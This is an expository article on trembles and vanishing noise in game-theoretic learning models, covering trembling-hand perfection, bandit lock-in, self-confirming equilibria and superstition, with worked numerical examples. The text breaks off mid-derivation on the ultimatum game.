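# Trembles and vanishing noise in learning models: when small random mistakes free a population from a wrong action

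## What is a tremble, and what does it mean to let it vanish?

In game theory, a tremble is a random departure, with small probability ε, from the action that a player's rule prescribes. Economists who study learning use trembles to examine lock-in, in which people, firms or computer programs that learn from experience settle on a worse action and would never leave it by following their learning rule alone. This can happen because they never try the alternative or because each of them is waiting for the others to switch. Theorists add trembles to the learning rule, work out what the learners do in the long run, and then take the limit of that result as ε shrinks to zero. They call this limit vanishing noise.

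Trembles entered game theory when Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, used small mistakes to distinguish credible equilibria from non-credible ones. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, report that Selten thanked John Harsanyi for the suggestion. Selten's theory involves no learning. Trembles came into learning models later, where the same small probability has two further uses.

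### Payoff tables and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a small table. For example, suppose a firm is considering entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, already holds. The entrant enters or stays out. The incumbent decides in advance whether to yield or fight a price war if the entrant comes. The payoffs below come from an example in *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), which doesn't include the market story. The entrant's payoff is first in each cell.

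| | Incumbent yields | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Entrant enters | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do or what the player believes they do. If the incumbent yields, the entrant's best response is to enter, which gives it 3 instead of 2. If the incumbent fights, the entrant's best response is to stay out. If the entrant enters, the incumbent's best response is to yield, which gives it 1 instead of 0. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 either way, so both of its actions are best responses.

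A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. This game has two in which nobody randomises. In one the entrant enters and the incumbent yields. In the other the entrant stays out and the incumbent stands ready to fight. The enter-and-yield equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player has only one best response. The stay-out equilibrium is not, because the threat to fight costs the incumbent nothing as long as nobody puts it to the test. (If the incumbent may toss a coin, there are more equilibria of the stay-out kind, one for every probability of fighting from one half upwards. They share the same weakness.)

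An equilibrium is a resting point, and its definition does not specify how anyone gets there. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), game theory specifies the rational outcome, while reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, specifies a procedure that could bring an agent to it through experience. Economists have their own learning procedures, which they write as Markov chains. A Markov chain gives the probability of each possible state next period based on the current state alone. The state might be the number of people in a population who currently use each action.

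In *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Yildiz works through a small game in which two players each choose A or B. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each period, each player chooses the best response to the other's last action. If both chose the same action, they repeat it, even if that action is B and both choosing A would double their payoffs. Both choosing A and both choosing B are therefore absorbing states, which the process never leaves without trembles. If the players chose different actions, they swap actions every period and never match.

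### Three uses of a tremble

Each player now follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. The random choice has several names, including "mutation" in evolutionary models and "random experiment" when the player is trying something out. Its purpose matters more than its name, and three purposes are easily confused.

Selten used trembles to test whether an equilibrium is robust. The theorist supposes that every player may slip, even if none ever does, and checks whether the equilibrium choices are still best responses. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) describes two ways to understand trembles. In the first, players really do make mistakes, and it makes no sense to consider a game in which mistakes are impossible. In the second, a tremble represents each player's slight doubt about what the others will do, though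 players have no such doubt about their own plans.

Trembles can also supply evidence about actions that nobody would otherwise take. For example, someone who enters a market by accident finds out how the incumbent reacts. Fudenberg and He treat trembles as deliberate experiments by players who are unsure how others behave, so a player with more to gain from an action tries it more often. These players want the information that trembles provide, whereas trembles in a robustness test are a nuisance that players must allow for.

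Finally, a tremble can be a shock that moves a population. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a finite group of players in which successful strategies spread and mutations can occur in every period. If enough players mutate together, the best response of everybody else changes, and ordinary learning then takes the group to a different equilibrium. The argument requires ongoing mutations, because a single burst would only move the starting point. A low, steady rate of mutation drastically reduces the set of equilibria in which the population spends its time in the long run.

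### Selten's test, worked through

Selten was concerned with the parts of a game that play never reaches. An equilibrium can include foolish plans there, because a plan that is never carried out doesn't lower a player's payoff. Selten's 1965 definition of a "perfect" equilibrium required equilibrium play in every subgame, meaning every self-contained remainder of the game. By 1975 Selten had concluded that this did not remove all the difficulties, conceded that the word "perfect" had been premature, and renamed the old notion subgame perfection.

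The new definition removes unreached parts altogether. Each time a player has to move, there is a small probability ε of what Selten called "momentary insanity", and in that event every available action has some positive chance. A player who intends the mixture s therefore actually plays

(1 − ε)·s + ε·σ,

where σ gives positive probability to every action. Mistakes at different points, and by different players, are independent. In this perturbed game, an equilibrium is a set of intentions such that no player gains by changing their own, given that everybody trembles. Now take a sequence of perturbed games in which the tremble probabilities go to zero. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a set of choices that equilibria of such a sequence converge to. For a game in table form there is an equivalent statement that is easier to use: some sequence of fully mixed play, in which every action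 has positive probability, converges to the equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium choice is a best response to every member of the sequence.

In the entry game, start from the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. Let the entrant enter by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent's expected payoffs are then

- from yielding: 2(1 − ε) + 1·ε = 2 − ε
- from fighting: 2(1 − ε) + 0·ε = 2 − 2ε

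Yielding pays the incumbent ε more than fighting. This gap is positive for every ε above zero, however small, so no incumbent who allows for mistakes will intend to fight. The incumbent then fights only by accident, again with probability ε. Entering pays the entrant 3(1 − ε) + 1·ε = 3 − 2ε, against 2 for staying out, so entering is better whenever ε is below one half. Only the equilibrium with entry and yielding survives.

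The test has ruled out a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and is worse in at least one case. Fighting gives the incumbent the same payoff as yielding if the entrant stays out and a lower one if the entrant comes in. Van Damme states that in games in table form, no trembling-hand perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, and that with two players, every Nash equilibrium that avoids such strategies passes the test. Selten proved that at least one perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players forget neither their own moves nor what they once knew. Passing the test does not mean that the players do well. The incumbent earns 1 in the surviving equilibrium and 2 in the other, and the players' combined payoff is 4 in both.

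The definition is also more lenient than it looks, because an equilibrium has to survive only one sequence of vanishing trembles, not all of them. Van Damme's full example has one more row, which in the market story would be a botched entry. It pays the entrant 0 whatever happens, and it pays the incumbent 1 for yielding and, say, 3 for fighting. No sensible entrant would choose it. But suppose an entrant who means to stay out makes a botched entry or a competent one by mistake, each with probability ε. Yielding then earns the incumbent ε + ε = 2ε from these mistakes, and fighting earns 3ε, so fighting is the best response and the entrant stays out. Adding the botched entry therefore makes the discredited equilibrium trembling-hand perfect.

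Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, responded with proper equilibrium. If one action would earn a player less than another, the player trembles onto the worse action at most ε times as often as onto the better one, with ε again going to zero. At least one proper equilibrium always exists, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. In the enlarged entry game, botched entry becomes much rarer than the other mistake, so the incumbent prefers to yield and the threat fails again. The relative likelihood of different mistakes can therefore decide the outcome even when all of them are vanishing, and the same difficulty arises when whole populations tremble.

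A deeper objection is that an unexpected move may not be a mistake at all. Van Damme describes a game in which one player can take a sure payoff of 2 or go on to a second stage, where coordinating with an opponent brings that player either 3 or 1, and failing to coordinate brings nothing. In one equilibrium the player takes the 2, expecting only 1 from going on. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect and even proper, because the opponent can treat any departure from it as a slip. But a player who gives up a sure 2 is most plausibly aiming for the 3, and an opponent who sees this should coordinate on that outcome, which would make the departure profitable. Trembles as Selten defined them carry no information about intentions, an assumption that is harder to defend for players who experiment on purpose than for those who make accidental mistakes.

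### Why take a limit at all?

Theorists add mistakes and then shrink them toward zero because, at ε = 0, some questions have no answer and others have too many.

Suppose the incumbent in the enlarged game can see that the entrant has come in, but not whether the entry is competent or botched. If the entrant was certain to stay out, both kinds of entry had probability zero, so the rule for conditional probability gives 0/0 as the probability that the entry is botched. If both kinds of entry are trembles with probability ε, the same rule gives ε/(ε + ε), which is one half for every positive ε and so also in the limit as ε goes to zero. Van Damme explains that David Kreps and Robert Wilson built this step into their notion of equilibrium in 1982, which requires beliefs at a point that play never reaches to be the limit of beliefs under fully mixed play.

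The usual problem with learning models is that they allow too many long-run predictions. In the A-or-B game without trembles, the players spend all their time on A if they began there and none if they began on B, so anyone unsure of the starting point can defend any share in between. Once both players tremble, every state can be reached from every other, and the chain has a single stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state. In Yildiz's two-player example, this share is a quarter for each of the four combinations of actions, however small ε is. A unique prediction can therefore be uninformative. Each player here reacts to one opponent's last move, so the same number of slips undoes either convention and the higher payoff from A makes no difference, though larger populations behave differently.

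If ε is fixed at, say, 5 percent, the result mixes the wrong actions that are themselves trembles with the effect of trembles on what people choose when they are not trembling. Only that effect bears on lock-in. Shrinking ε removes the trembles themselves from the result, and the theorist doesn't have to defend a particular error rate that nobody has measured. For some practical purposes, though, one should still fix ε.

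The order of the two limits also matters. Researchers usually hold ε fixed, let learning run its course, and only then send ε to zero. Sending ε to zero first would remove the trembles before they had any effect, and the population would stay wherever its history had left it. This question does not arise in Selten's test, which involves no passage of time.

### Two kinds of lock-in

The entry game and the A-or-B game get stuck for different reasons. In the entry game, an entrant who is convinced that the incumbent would fight, when it would actually yield, stays out and earns 2 every period. Only entering could contradict the belief, so the entrant never sees evidence against it. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* makes the general point that when players do not observe the strategies their opponents have chosen, learning can settle at states that are not even Nash equilibria, because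 wrong beliefs about unreached parts of the game can persist. The entrant can get the missing evidence alone, since a few entries, accidental or not, would show that entering earns 3.

Two players can both choose B without holding any false beliefs. Each knows that they would both get more if they both chose A, and each correctly expects the other to choose B. A player who switches to A alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both choosing B is a convention and a strict Nash equilibrium, so a better-informed player would still choose B. Trembles help here only if enough of them happen together. If a hundred people playing B meet at random under the same payoffs, switching to A raises a player's expected payoff only when more than 33 of the other 99 have already switched.

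## Why can a learner who never errs settle on a wrong action?

A learner can get stuck on a wrong action even without an opponent, much like the entrant who wrongly expects a price war. The standard model is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In every period, a learner chooses one of two actions, or arms, and receives a random payoff. Each arm has a fixed payoff distribution, which the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the payoff of the chosen arm. Each choice therefore earns a payoff now and provides evidence for later choices. A learner who never errs updates beliefs correctly and always takes the action that the learning rule prescribes.

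Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought the model into economics. The learner is a seller who does not know how demand responds to price, and each possible price is an arm. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe the question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn demand eventually. Rothschild showed that in general the answer is no, since a seller choosing between two prices can follow an optimal policy and still charge the worse one for ever.

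### An unlucky start

Suppose one action always pays 0.45, and the learner knows this. The other is risky. It pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its true success rate is 0.6, so it is better by 0.15 per period on average. The learner starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule then gives an estimated success rate of

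(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

The learner is greedy, which means always taking the action with the higher estimate.

| Results of the risky action so far | Chance of this run | Estimate | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | Risky |
| Failure | 0.4 | 1/3 | Safe, for ever |
| Success, failure | 0.24 | 1/2 | Risky |
| Success, failure, failure | 0.096 | 2/5 | Safe, for ever |

The safe action gives no information about the risky one, so an estimate that falls below 0.45 stays there. The two runs that end the trials together leave 49.6 percent of learners stuck within three trials. Longer unlucky runs bring the total to about 61 percent. The other 39 percent keep taking the risky action forever and learn its true success rate.

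A low estimate of the risky action is reasonable after one failure, and a learner who kept trying the action would correct it. But a learner whose estimate is too low stops choosing the action, so they get no more evidence about it and never discover the mistake. A learner whose estimate is too high keeps choosing the action and finds out.

Computer scientists long assumed that greedy learning fails in simple cases like this one, but general proofs are recent. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two independent arms, the greedy rule abandons the better one with a probability that scales with the difference between their average payoffs. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) considers learners who know something about how the payoffs of different actions are related, and gives an exact condition, called partial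 identifiability, for greedy learning to succeed in the long run. When the condition holds, almost any other rule succeeds too. The condition fails in the example above because a payoff of 0.45 from the safe action is compatible with every possible success rate for the risky one.

### What a tremble adds

Now let the learner tremble. In each period, with probability ε, the learner takes the action that the greedy rule does not prescribe. (The usual computer version, ε-greedy exploration, picks at random from all the actions, so with two actions half of its random picks land on the preferred one anyway and the costs below are half as large.)

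A learner who has given up on the risky action now tries it once every 1/ε periods on average. However small ε is, the number of trials grows without limit. By the law of large numbers, the share of successes converges to 0.6, and so does the estimate, because the 1 and the 2 that the prior adds to the formula matter less and less. The estimate can therefore be below 0.45 only a finite number of times. From some date on, the learner always prefers the risky action and takes the safe one only by trembling, which lowers the long-run average payoff by 0.15ε per period.

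The long-run average payoff is 0.5985 when ε is 1 percent and 0.59985 when ε is 0.1 percent. As ε shrinks toward zero, the average approaches 0.6 and the share of learners locked in stays at zero. But at ε = 0, about 61 percent of learners are locked in and the average payoff across learners is about 0.51. Because the long-run outcome jumps at ε = 0, a model with no trembles is a poor approximation of a model with very rare ones.

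The jump appears only if learning finishes before ε shrinks, and a tremble rate of one in ten thousand is little help to someone with a hundred choices to make. The tremble also doesn't depend on whether the neglected action is worth trying again. If the true success rate were 0.3, the safe action would be the right one, and the learner would lose the same 0.15ε per period by continuing to confirm it.

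### Why a patient learner may still stop

The greedy rule ignores the value of information, so patience might seem to be the cure. It helps, but not completely. Suppose the learner has a discount factor of 0.9, so that a payoff next period is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now, and chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff. After one failure the estimate is 1/3. One possible plan is to try the risky action once more, stay with it after a success and return to the safe action after a failure. A success would raise the estimate to 1/2. Expressed as an average per period, the plan is worth

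0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 0.45) ≈ 0.453.

This is slightly more than 0.45, so the patient learner tries again where the greedy one has already stopped. After a second failure the estimate is 1/4. Even on the generous assumption that one success would reveal the true rate, another trial is now worth only about 0.444, so the patient learner stops too. The first two trials both fail with probability 0.16, so at least 16 percent of these learners settle on the worse action forever, because stopping is the optimal plan given what they know.

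A higher discount factor delays the point at which the learner stops trying the risky action, but never removes it. After a long enough run of failures, another trial lowers the expected payoff in the current period by nearly 0.45, and the risky action is so unlikely to be good that the discounted gain from trying it is smaller than this loss. Every finite run of failures has positive probability. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, state the general result for independent arms: a learner who discounts the future at all has a positive chance of optimally settling on an inferior arm.

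Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, show the stopping rule in a simpler case. A safe action yields 2, and a risky one yields 3 or 0. The learner considers only two possible values for the chance of getting 3, 1/2 and 5/6, and stops experimenting once the probability it assigns to 1/2 passes a threshold. The threshold rises with patience, but an unlucky start can still push the learner's belief past it when the true chance is 5/6.

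Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one scores the learner. Much of computer science adds up the learner's losses, without discounting, relative to someone who knew the best arm from the start. By that standard the discounting learner's expected loss grows without limit, because there is a positive probability of settling on a worse arm forever. Francetich and Kreps object that a learner who cares more about the near future is right not to give up early rewards for certainty. In their simulations, popular methods that are sure to find the best arm can earn less, after discounting, than methods that weigh the rewards lost by exploring. They also prove that the value of the optimal plan approaches the full-information payoff as the discount factor goes to one, so very patient learners lose little from lock-in. Trembles remove lock-in, but a learner following the optimal plan would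 not choose to add them.

### When the evidence runs out

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, placed such examples in a general theory. They found that under broad conditions a learner's beliefs settle, though not necessarily on the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in some problems but not others. Battigalli and Lanzani give a version of the argument for finitely many actions and theories, with a prior that assigns the true theory positive probability.

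The proof starts from the fact that a learner who updates correctly expects to give each theory the same probability tomorrow as today. These probabilities therefore form a bounded martingale, which converges with probability one. Once beliefs have converged, all the theories the learner still considers possible must predict the same results for any action the learner still takes infinitely often. Such an action has no value as an experiment, so the learner must be taking it for its immediate payoff. If only one action is best for the immediate payoff, the process ends in a self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the learner's choice is best given beliefs that match everything the learner observes, but beliefs about untried actions may be false.

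A learner can thus get locked in only if, at some belief, the most profitable action has outcomes that are equally likely under all the remaining theories. A safe action with a known payoff is the obvious case. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, McLennan (1984) found a less obvious one, in which the seller can choose any price in a range and every customer's response is random.

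In a numerical example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller quotes each customer a price p between 0.5 and 1.5, and the customer either buys or leaves. The chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p (the steep demand curve) or 0.8 − 0.3p (the flat one). The best price is 0.78 for the steep curve and 1.33 for the flat one. At a price of 1, both curves give a one-half chance of a sale, so sales at that price provide no information about which curve is true. A seller who gives the flat curve a probability of two thirds and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer charges exactly 1.

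A seller can end at that belief without starting there. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, the belief of a seller who looks only one sale ahead can never jump over the critical value. Suppose the seller starts at one half. If the flat curve is true, the belief cannot reach 1 and must converge to two thirds, so the seller never finds out. If the steep curve is true, the belief ends at either 0 or two thirds. Before any sale, the expected final belief must equal the starting belief of one half, so the overall chance of ending at two thirds is 3/4, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The chance that the flat curve is true and the belief ends at two thirds is 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for the steep curve. Since the steep curve is true with probability 1/2, a seller facing it gets stuck half the time. Being stuck costs about 6 percent of revenue if the flat curve is true and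 about 8 percent if the steep one is.

McLennan showed that this can also happen to a seller who cares about later customers and follows the optimal policy. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (2020), Simon Loertscher and McLennan explain that the result covers discount factors from zero up to some positive bound. Patience matters more here than in the bandit. With two separate actions, an experiment sacrifices at least some minimum expected payoff, and after enough bad news that loss is too large for any learner who discounts. With a continuous range of prices, the seller can make the loss as small as it likes by moving the price slightly, but a small move reveals very little. A very patient seller generally avoids prices close to the uninformative one and jumps from one side of it to the other. Loertscher and McLennan also expect traps of this kind to be typical only when each trial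 has two possible results, such as sale or no sale, because with more results two theories rarely give every result the same probability.

Deliberate experiments free the seller. Harrison and colleagues had the seller charge a fixed experimental price whenever the belief came close to two thirds. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the best-tuned version lost in total only about as much as a seller who knew the demand would expect to earn from four customers, counting those who don't buy. When they set the experimental price to 1, the loss rose to the expected earnings from 113 to 144 customers. A random departure can be just as useless if it always leads to an action whose results fit every theory equally well.

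### Learners who watch their neighbours

Watching other people can replace trembles only if somebody else tries the action that a learner has given up on. Banihashem and colleagues study customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier choices and results, and choose once. If every customer goes by the averages, together they behave like a single greedy learner. With the payoffs and prior of the earlier example, about 61 percent of such populations would permanently abandon the better product, in most cases because the first buyer was unlucky. A small share of optimists, who judge each product by the upper end of what the data allow, can cut the losses sharply if they are optimistic enough, because they keep trying a product after the others have given up and everyone sees the results.

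Populations do better when many people begin at the same time. If ten learners with the same prior all try the risky action in the first period and pool their results, they abandon it at once only if four or fewer succeed. The probability of this is about 17 percent, compared with 40 percent for a learner alone. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) analyses people who each see their own neighbours' experience. In a connected society, where information can pass between any two people through a chain of neighbours, everybody earns the same in the long run. If the actions have different payoffs, everybody therefore ends up with the same action, but it is the best one only under further conditions on people's initial beliefs and on who observes whom. A working-paper version, *Learning from Neighbors*, identifies local independence, which roughly means that some people draw on separate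 pools of experience, as a great help.

Learning in a group can also make it harder to find the best action. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, compare simple learning rules in isolation and in networks, including greedy rules with a tremble rate that falls over time. They point out that Bala and Goyal's greedy learners would not reliably find the best action alone, and that some rules that do find it alone may fail in some groups. Patient learners have another reason to experiment less in a group, because they can let others take the risks. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study players who share what they learn about a risky action. They find that free-riding leaves experimentation inefficiently low in every equilibrium in which players act only on their current beliefs.

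## Do trembles correct false beliefs about moves that are never made?

A learner can find out what a slot machine pays by pulling its arm. In a game played in sequence, however, an action's payoff may depend on how another player would respond later, and players see only the moves that are actually made, which form the path of play. A false belief about what a player would do at a position off this path can last because nobody sees what that player would do there. Reaching the position may take a tremble by one player or trembles by two players in a row.

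### A belief that play never tests

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct at every position that play reaches. In a Nash equilibrium, each player must also be right about what would happen if they alone deviated.

*Learning and Equilibrium* illustrates the difference with a three-player game that goes back to the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps. Player 1 continues or stops. If player 1 continues, player 2 continues or stops. If either of them stops, player 3 goes left or right without knowing who stopped.

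| | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| One stops, player 3 goes left | 3 | 0 |
| One stops, player 3 goes right | 0 | 3 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 3 to go right, and player 2 expects player 3 to go left. Each expects to earn 0 by stopping, so both continue and earn 1. Player 3 never moves, so neither of the others sees evidence against their belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium has the same outcome. If player 3 would actually go left with probability q, stopping would earn player 1 3q and player 2 3(1 − q). For neither to gain by stopping, q would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible.

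Players 1 and 2 may disagree about what player 3 would do even if they know player 3's payoffs. If going right is better for player 3 whoever stopped, they can work that out and agree. But if it is better after one of them stops and worse after the other does, player 3 has to guess who stopped, and players 1 and 2 can reasonably disagree about that guess. Trembles settle the disagreement because players 1 and 2 both see what player 3 does whenever player 1 stops by accident. As long as player 3's behaviour stays the same, at least one of them eventually finds that stopping gives a higher payoff than continuing.

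With two players and one person in each role, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. The entrant who wrongly expects a price war stays out, just as in the Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent really would fight. In the three-player game, no single plan for player 3 matches both false beliefs. When a population fills each role, different people in the same role can hold different beliefs, so outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows become possible even with two roles.

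### What patient players find out for themselves

Trembles could come from the players' curiosity. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) studied populations of players who live for a fixed number of periods, meet at random to play a game, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They see only the moves in their own matches. Newcomers replace those who leave, so somebody is always learning, yet the share of players taking each action can stay constant. If lives are long and players are very patient, these shares come close to those of a Nash equilibrium.

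The result depends on the order of two limits. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine first let the length of life go to infinity, then let the discount factor go to one. At any fixed level of patience, the share of a lifetime that people spend on experiments shrinks to zero as lives get longer, so almost all observed play is what people consider best. Greater patience then makes people experiment enough, before they settle on what they consider best, to discover any profitable departure they could make alone. Experiments become rare because people have learned what they wanted to know, not because the model imposes an ε. The false beliefs that remain are about positions that no one person can reach alone.

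### Hammurabi's river

The second law in the code of Hammurabi, a king of ancient Babylon, settled accusations by having the accused leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. *Superstition and Rational Learning* asks why a ruler who could persuade people of this would not instead persuade them that lightning strikes criminals, which would need no judges or witnesses.

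In a simplified game, a suspect either commits a crime or does nothing. If the suspect does nothing, everyone gets a payoff of 0. After a crime, a witness accuses either the culprit or an innocent person. Suppose half of those who enter the river drown, guilty or not. Suppose also that death lowers a person's payoff by 10, a crime raises the criminal's by 2, and a false accusation raises the witness's by 2.

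If witnesses are honest, a suspect who commits a crime expects 2 − 5 = −3, so suspects do better to abstain. An honest witness expects −5, because the culprit survives half the time and the witness then dies. Lying is better for the witness, with a true expected payoff of 2 − 5 = −3. But a witness who believes that the river always spares the innocent expects 2 − 10 = −8 from lying and so tells the truth, which deters suspects from committing crimes.

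The lightning story fails because suspects can test it whenever they like. Patient young people commit a few crimes, learn that crime does not attract lightning, and keep committing crimes. A witness can test the river only after someone else commits a crime. Suppose a witness has a discount factor of 0.99 and gives a 10 percent chance to the truth, which is that the river is as likely to drown the innocent as the guilty. One lie has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−3) = −7.5, which is 2.5 less than honesty. If the river does drown both at the same rate, knowing this is worth 2 at each later accusation.

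- If the witness expects to testify every period, all those later gains have a discounted value of 2 × 99 = 198. Even allowing for the 10 percent chance that there is anything to gain, and the one-half chance that a single lie reveals it, the experiment is worth 9.9, so the witness lies to find out.
- If the witness expects to testify once every ten periods, the gains are worth at most 0.1 × 19.8 = 1.98, even if one lie settled the question. The witness never lies and never learns.

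Honest witnesses deter crime, and when there is little crime, witnesses have too little reason to test whether the river punishes lies. Each player is best thought of as a family or gang, so that what it learns survives when a member drowns. The argument depends on the river because if witnesses never risked punishment, they would know without experimenting that they would gain by lying, and honesty could not last.

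Fudenberg and Levine prove a general version for games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, each player moves at most once, and some technical conditions hold. A Nash equilibrium can survive learning by very patient people if the play that would follow any single departure from it is a self-confirming equilibrium. Whether it survives depends on people's initial beliefs. If the game has at most two moves in a row, only the backward induction outcome survives. Backward induction finds the best final move first and then works back to the start, and in these games it gives the same answer as subgame perfection.

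The game is only loosely based on the code, and nobody knows how often Babylonian witnesses got a chance to lie. The argument also requires that witnesses have no control over how often they get that chance, because someone who could commit crimes and blame others for them could test the river at will.

### One tremble or two

Now suppose that everyone trembles with probability ε at every move, starting from honest witnesses and no crime. A crime takes one tremble, so it happens with probability ε. A false accusation takes a tremble by the suspect and another by the witness, so it happens with probability ε². At ε = 1 percent, a crime tests the lightning story once every 100 periods on average, and a false accusation tests the river once every 10,000.

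If ε stays fixed, even the rarer test keeps happening, and the superstition eventually disappears. The power of ε matters more if experiments become less frequent over time. Kreps and Fudenberg considered players who experiment with probability 1/t in period t. The expected number of departures from the path is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but the expected number of double departures is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.6. Players one step from the path can therefore learn everything they need, while those who depend on two departures get only a few observations.

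People who choose their experiments may do even less than this. If crimes occur with probability ε, the value of knowing about the river is also proportional to ε, but the immediate loss from lying doesn't shrink. For small enough ε, witnesses therefore choose not to experiment and make false accusations only by accident. *Superstition and Rational Learning* shows that, as a result, the superstition survives at any given level of patience if the rate of accidental crime is below some threshold. This threshold falls to zero as patience grows, so the superstition breaks down if the crime rate is fixed and people become ever more patient.

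### Trembles that do reach backward induction

In a second three-player game, a false belief about a later move that is never reached can leave every player worse off. The players move in turn, and each can end the game or pass. Whoever ends it gets 1 and the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. By backward induction, everyone should pass. But player 2 may wrongly believe that player 3 would end the game, and so intend to end it first. Player 1 knows this and ends the game immediately. By Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, very patient learners can remain in this state.

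Trembles at a fixed rate ε would free the players from the wrong action. With probability about ε², players 1 and 2 both pass by accident. Player 3 then passes too, and player 2 earns 2. After enough of these accidents, player 2 starts to pass deliberately. From then on, player 1 earns about 2 from each accidental pass, and soon starts to pass deliberately as well. Learning works backwards from the end of the game, and each stage can begin once the later ones are nearly settled.

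Jehiel and Samet (2005), in *Learning to play games in extensive form by valuation*, proved that trembles can correct false beliefs even when players are very unsophisticated. Each player values a move at the average payoff from the rounds in which they made it, and chooses the move with the highest value, except when they occasionally tremble. If everyone follows this rule, with probability one there is a time after which play stays close to subgame perfection. If only one player follows it, that player is guaranteed only the payoff they could secure whatever the others did.

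Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, objected that players shouldn't err as often in their millionth game as in their first few. In one of Pak's models, a player keeps an imaginary urn of cards for each move. Each card records a payoff the move once brought, except for one wild card, which gives a random value. The player draws a card from every urn and chooses the move with the highest value. After n trials of a move, its wild card comes up with probability 1/(n + 1), so exploration declines with experience of that move, not with time. If a player had tried a move only four times, its wild card would keep coming up one time in five, and eventually a high random value would make the player try it again. Pak proved that players make every move infinitely often and that the probability of subgame-perfect play goes to one. Exploration at a rare position slows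 only when players reach it, so rare positions aren't underexplored as they are under the 1/t rule.

Pak also simulated 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, each lasting 2,000 rounds. Players who never explored got trapped in bad choices. A tremble rate of 1 percent gave worse results than 10 percent throughout, although it would do better in the very long run. Players with urns overtook both groups within 400 rounds.

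### Noise that protects a costly plan

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer the minimum. In laboratory experiments, the most common offer is about half, although one might expect even rare trembles to bring about backward induction in a game with only two moves.

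Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated large populations of proposers and responders who divide a pie of 40 units. All strategies were equally common at the start. They then spread under the replicator dynamics, a rule from biology in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The noise was the small fraction of each population that adopted strategies at random, and it ranged from 0.01 to 10 percent.

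| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Most common offer in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much or more | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

Backward induction gives an offer of 1. The results in the table depend almost entirely on the ratio of the two noise levels, so shrinking both by the same factor changes them little.

A version with two offers shows why. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. Apart from one payoff, this is the entry game, with the proposer as entrant and refusal as the price war. Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. Low offers earn proposers 3y on average, so proposers prefer high offers when y is below 2/3.

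Suppose nearly all offers are high. Refusing low offers then costs responders almost nothing, because only noisy proposers make them. The pressure on responders to become more accepting is therefore proportional to the proposers' noise, ε_P. Meanwhile the responders' own noise, ε_R, pulls y towards one half, since those who choose at random accept half the time. When both noise levels are small, the two forces balance if

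ε_R / ε_P = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

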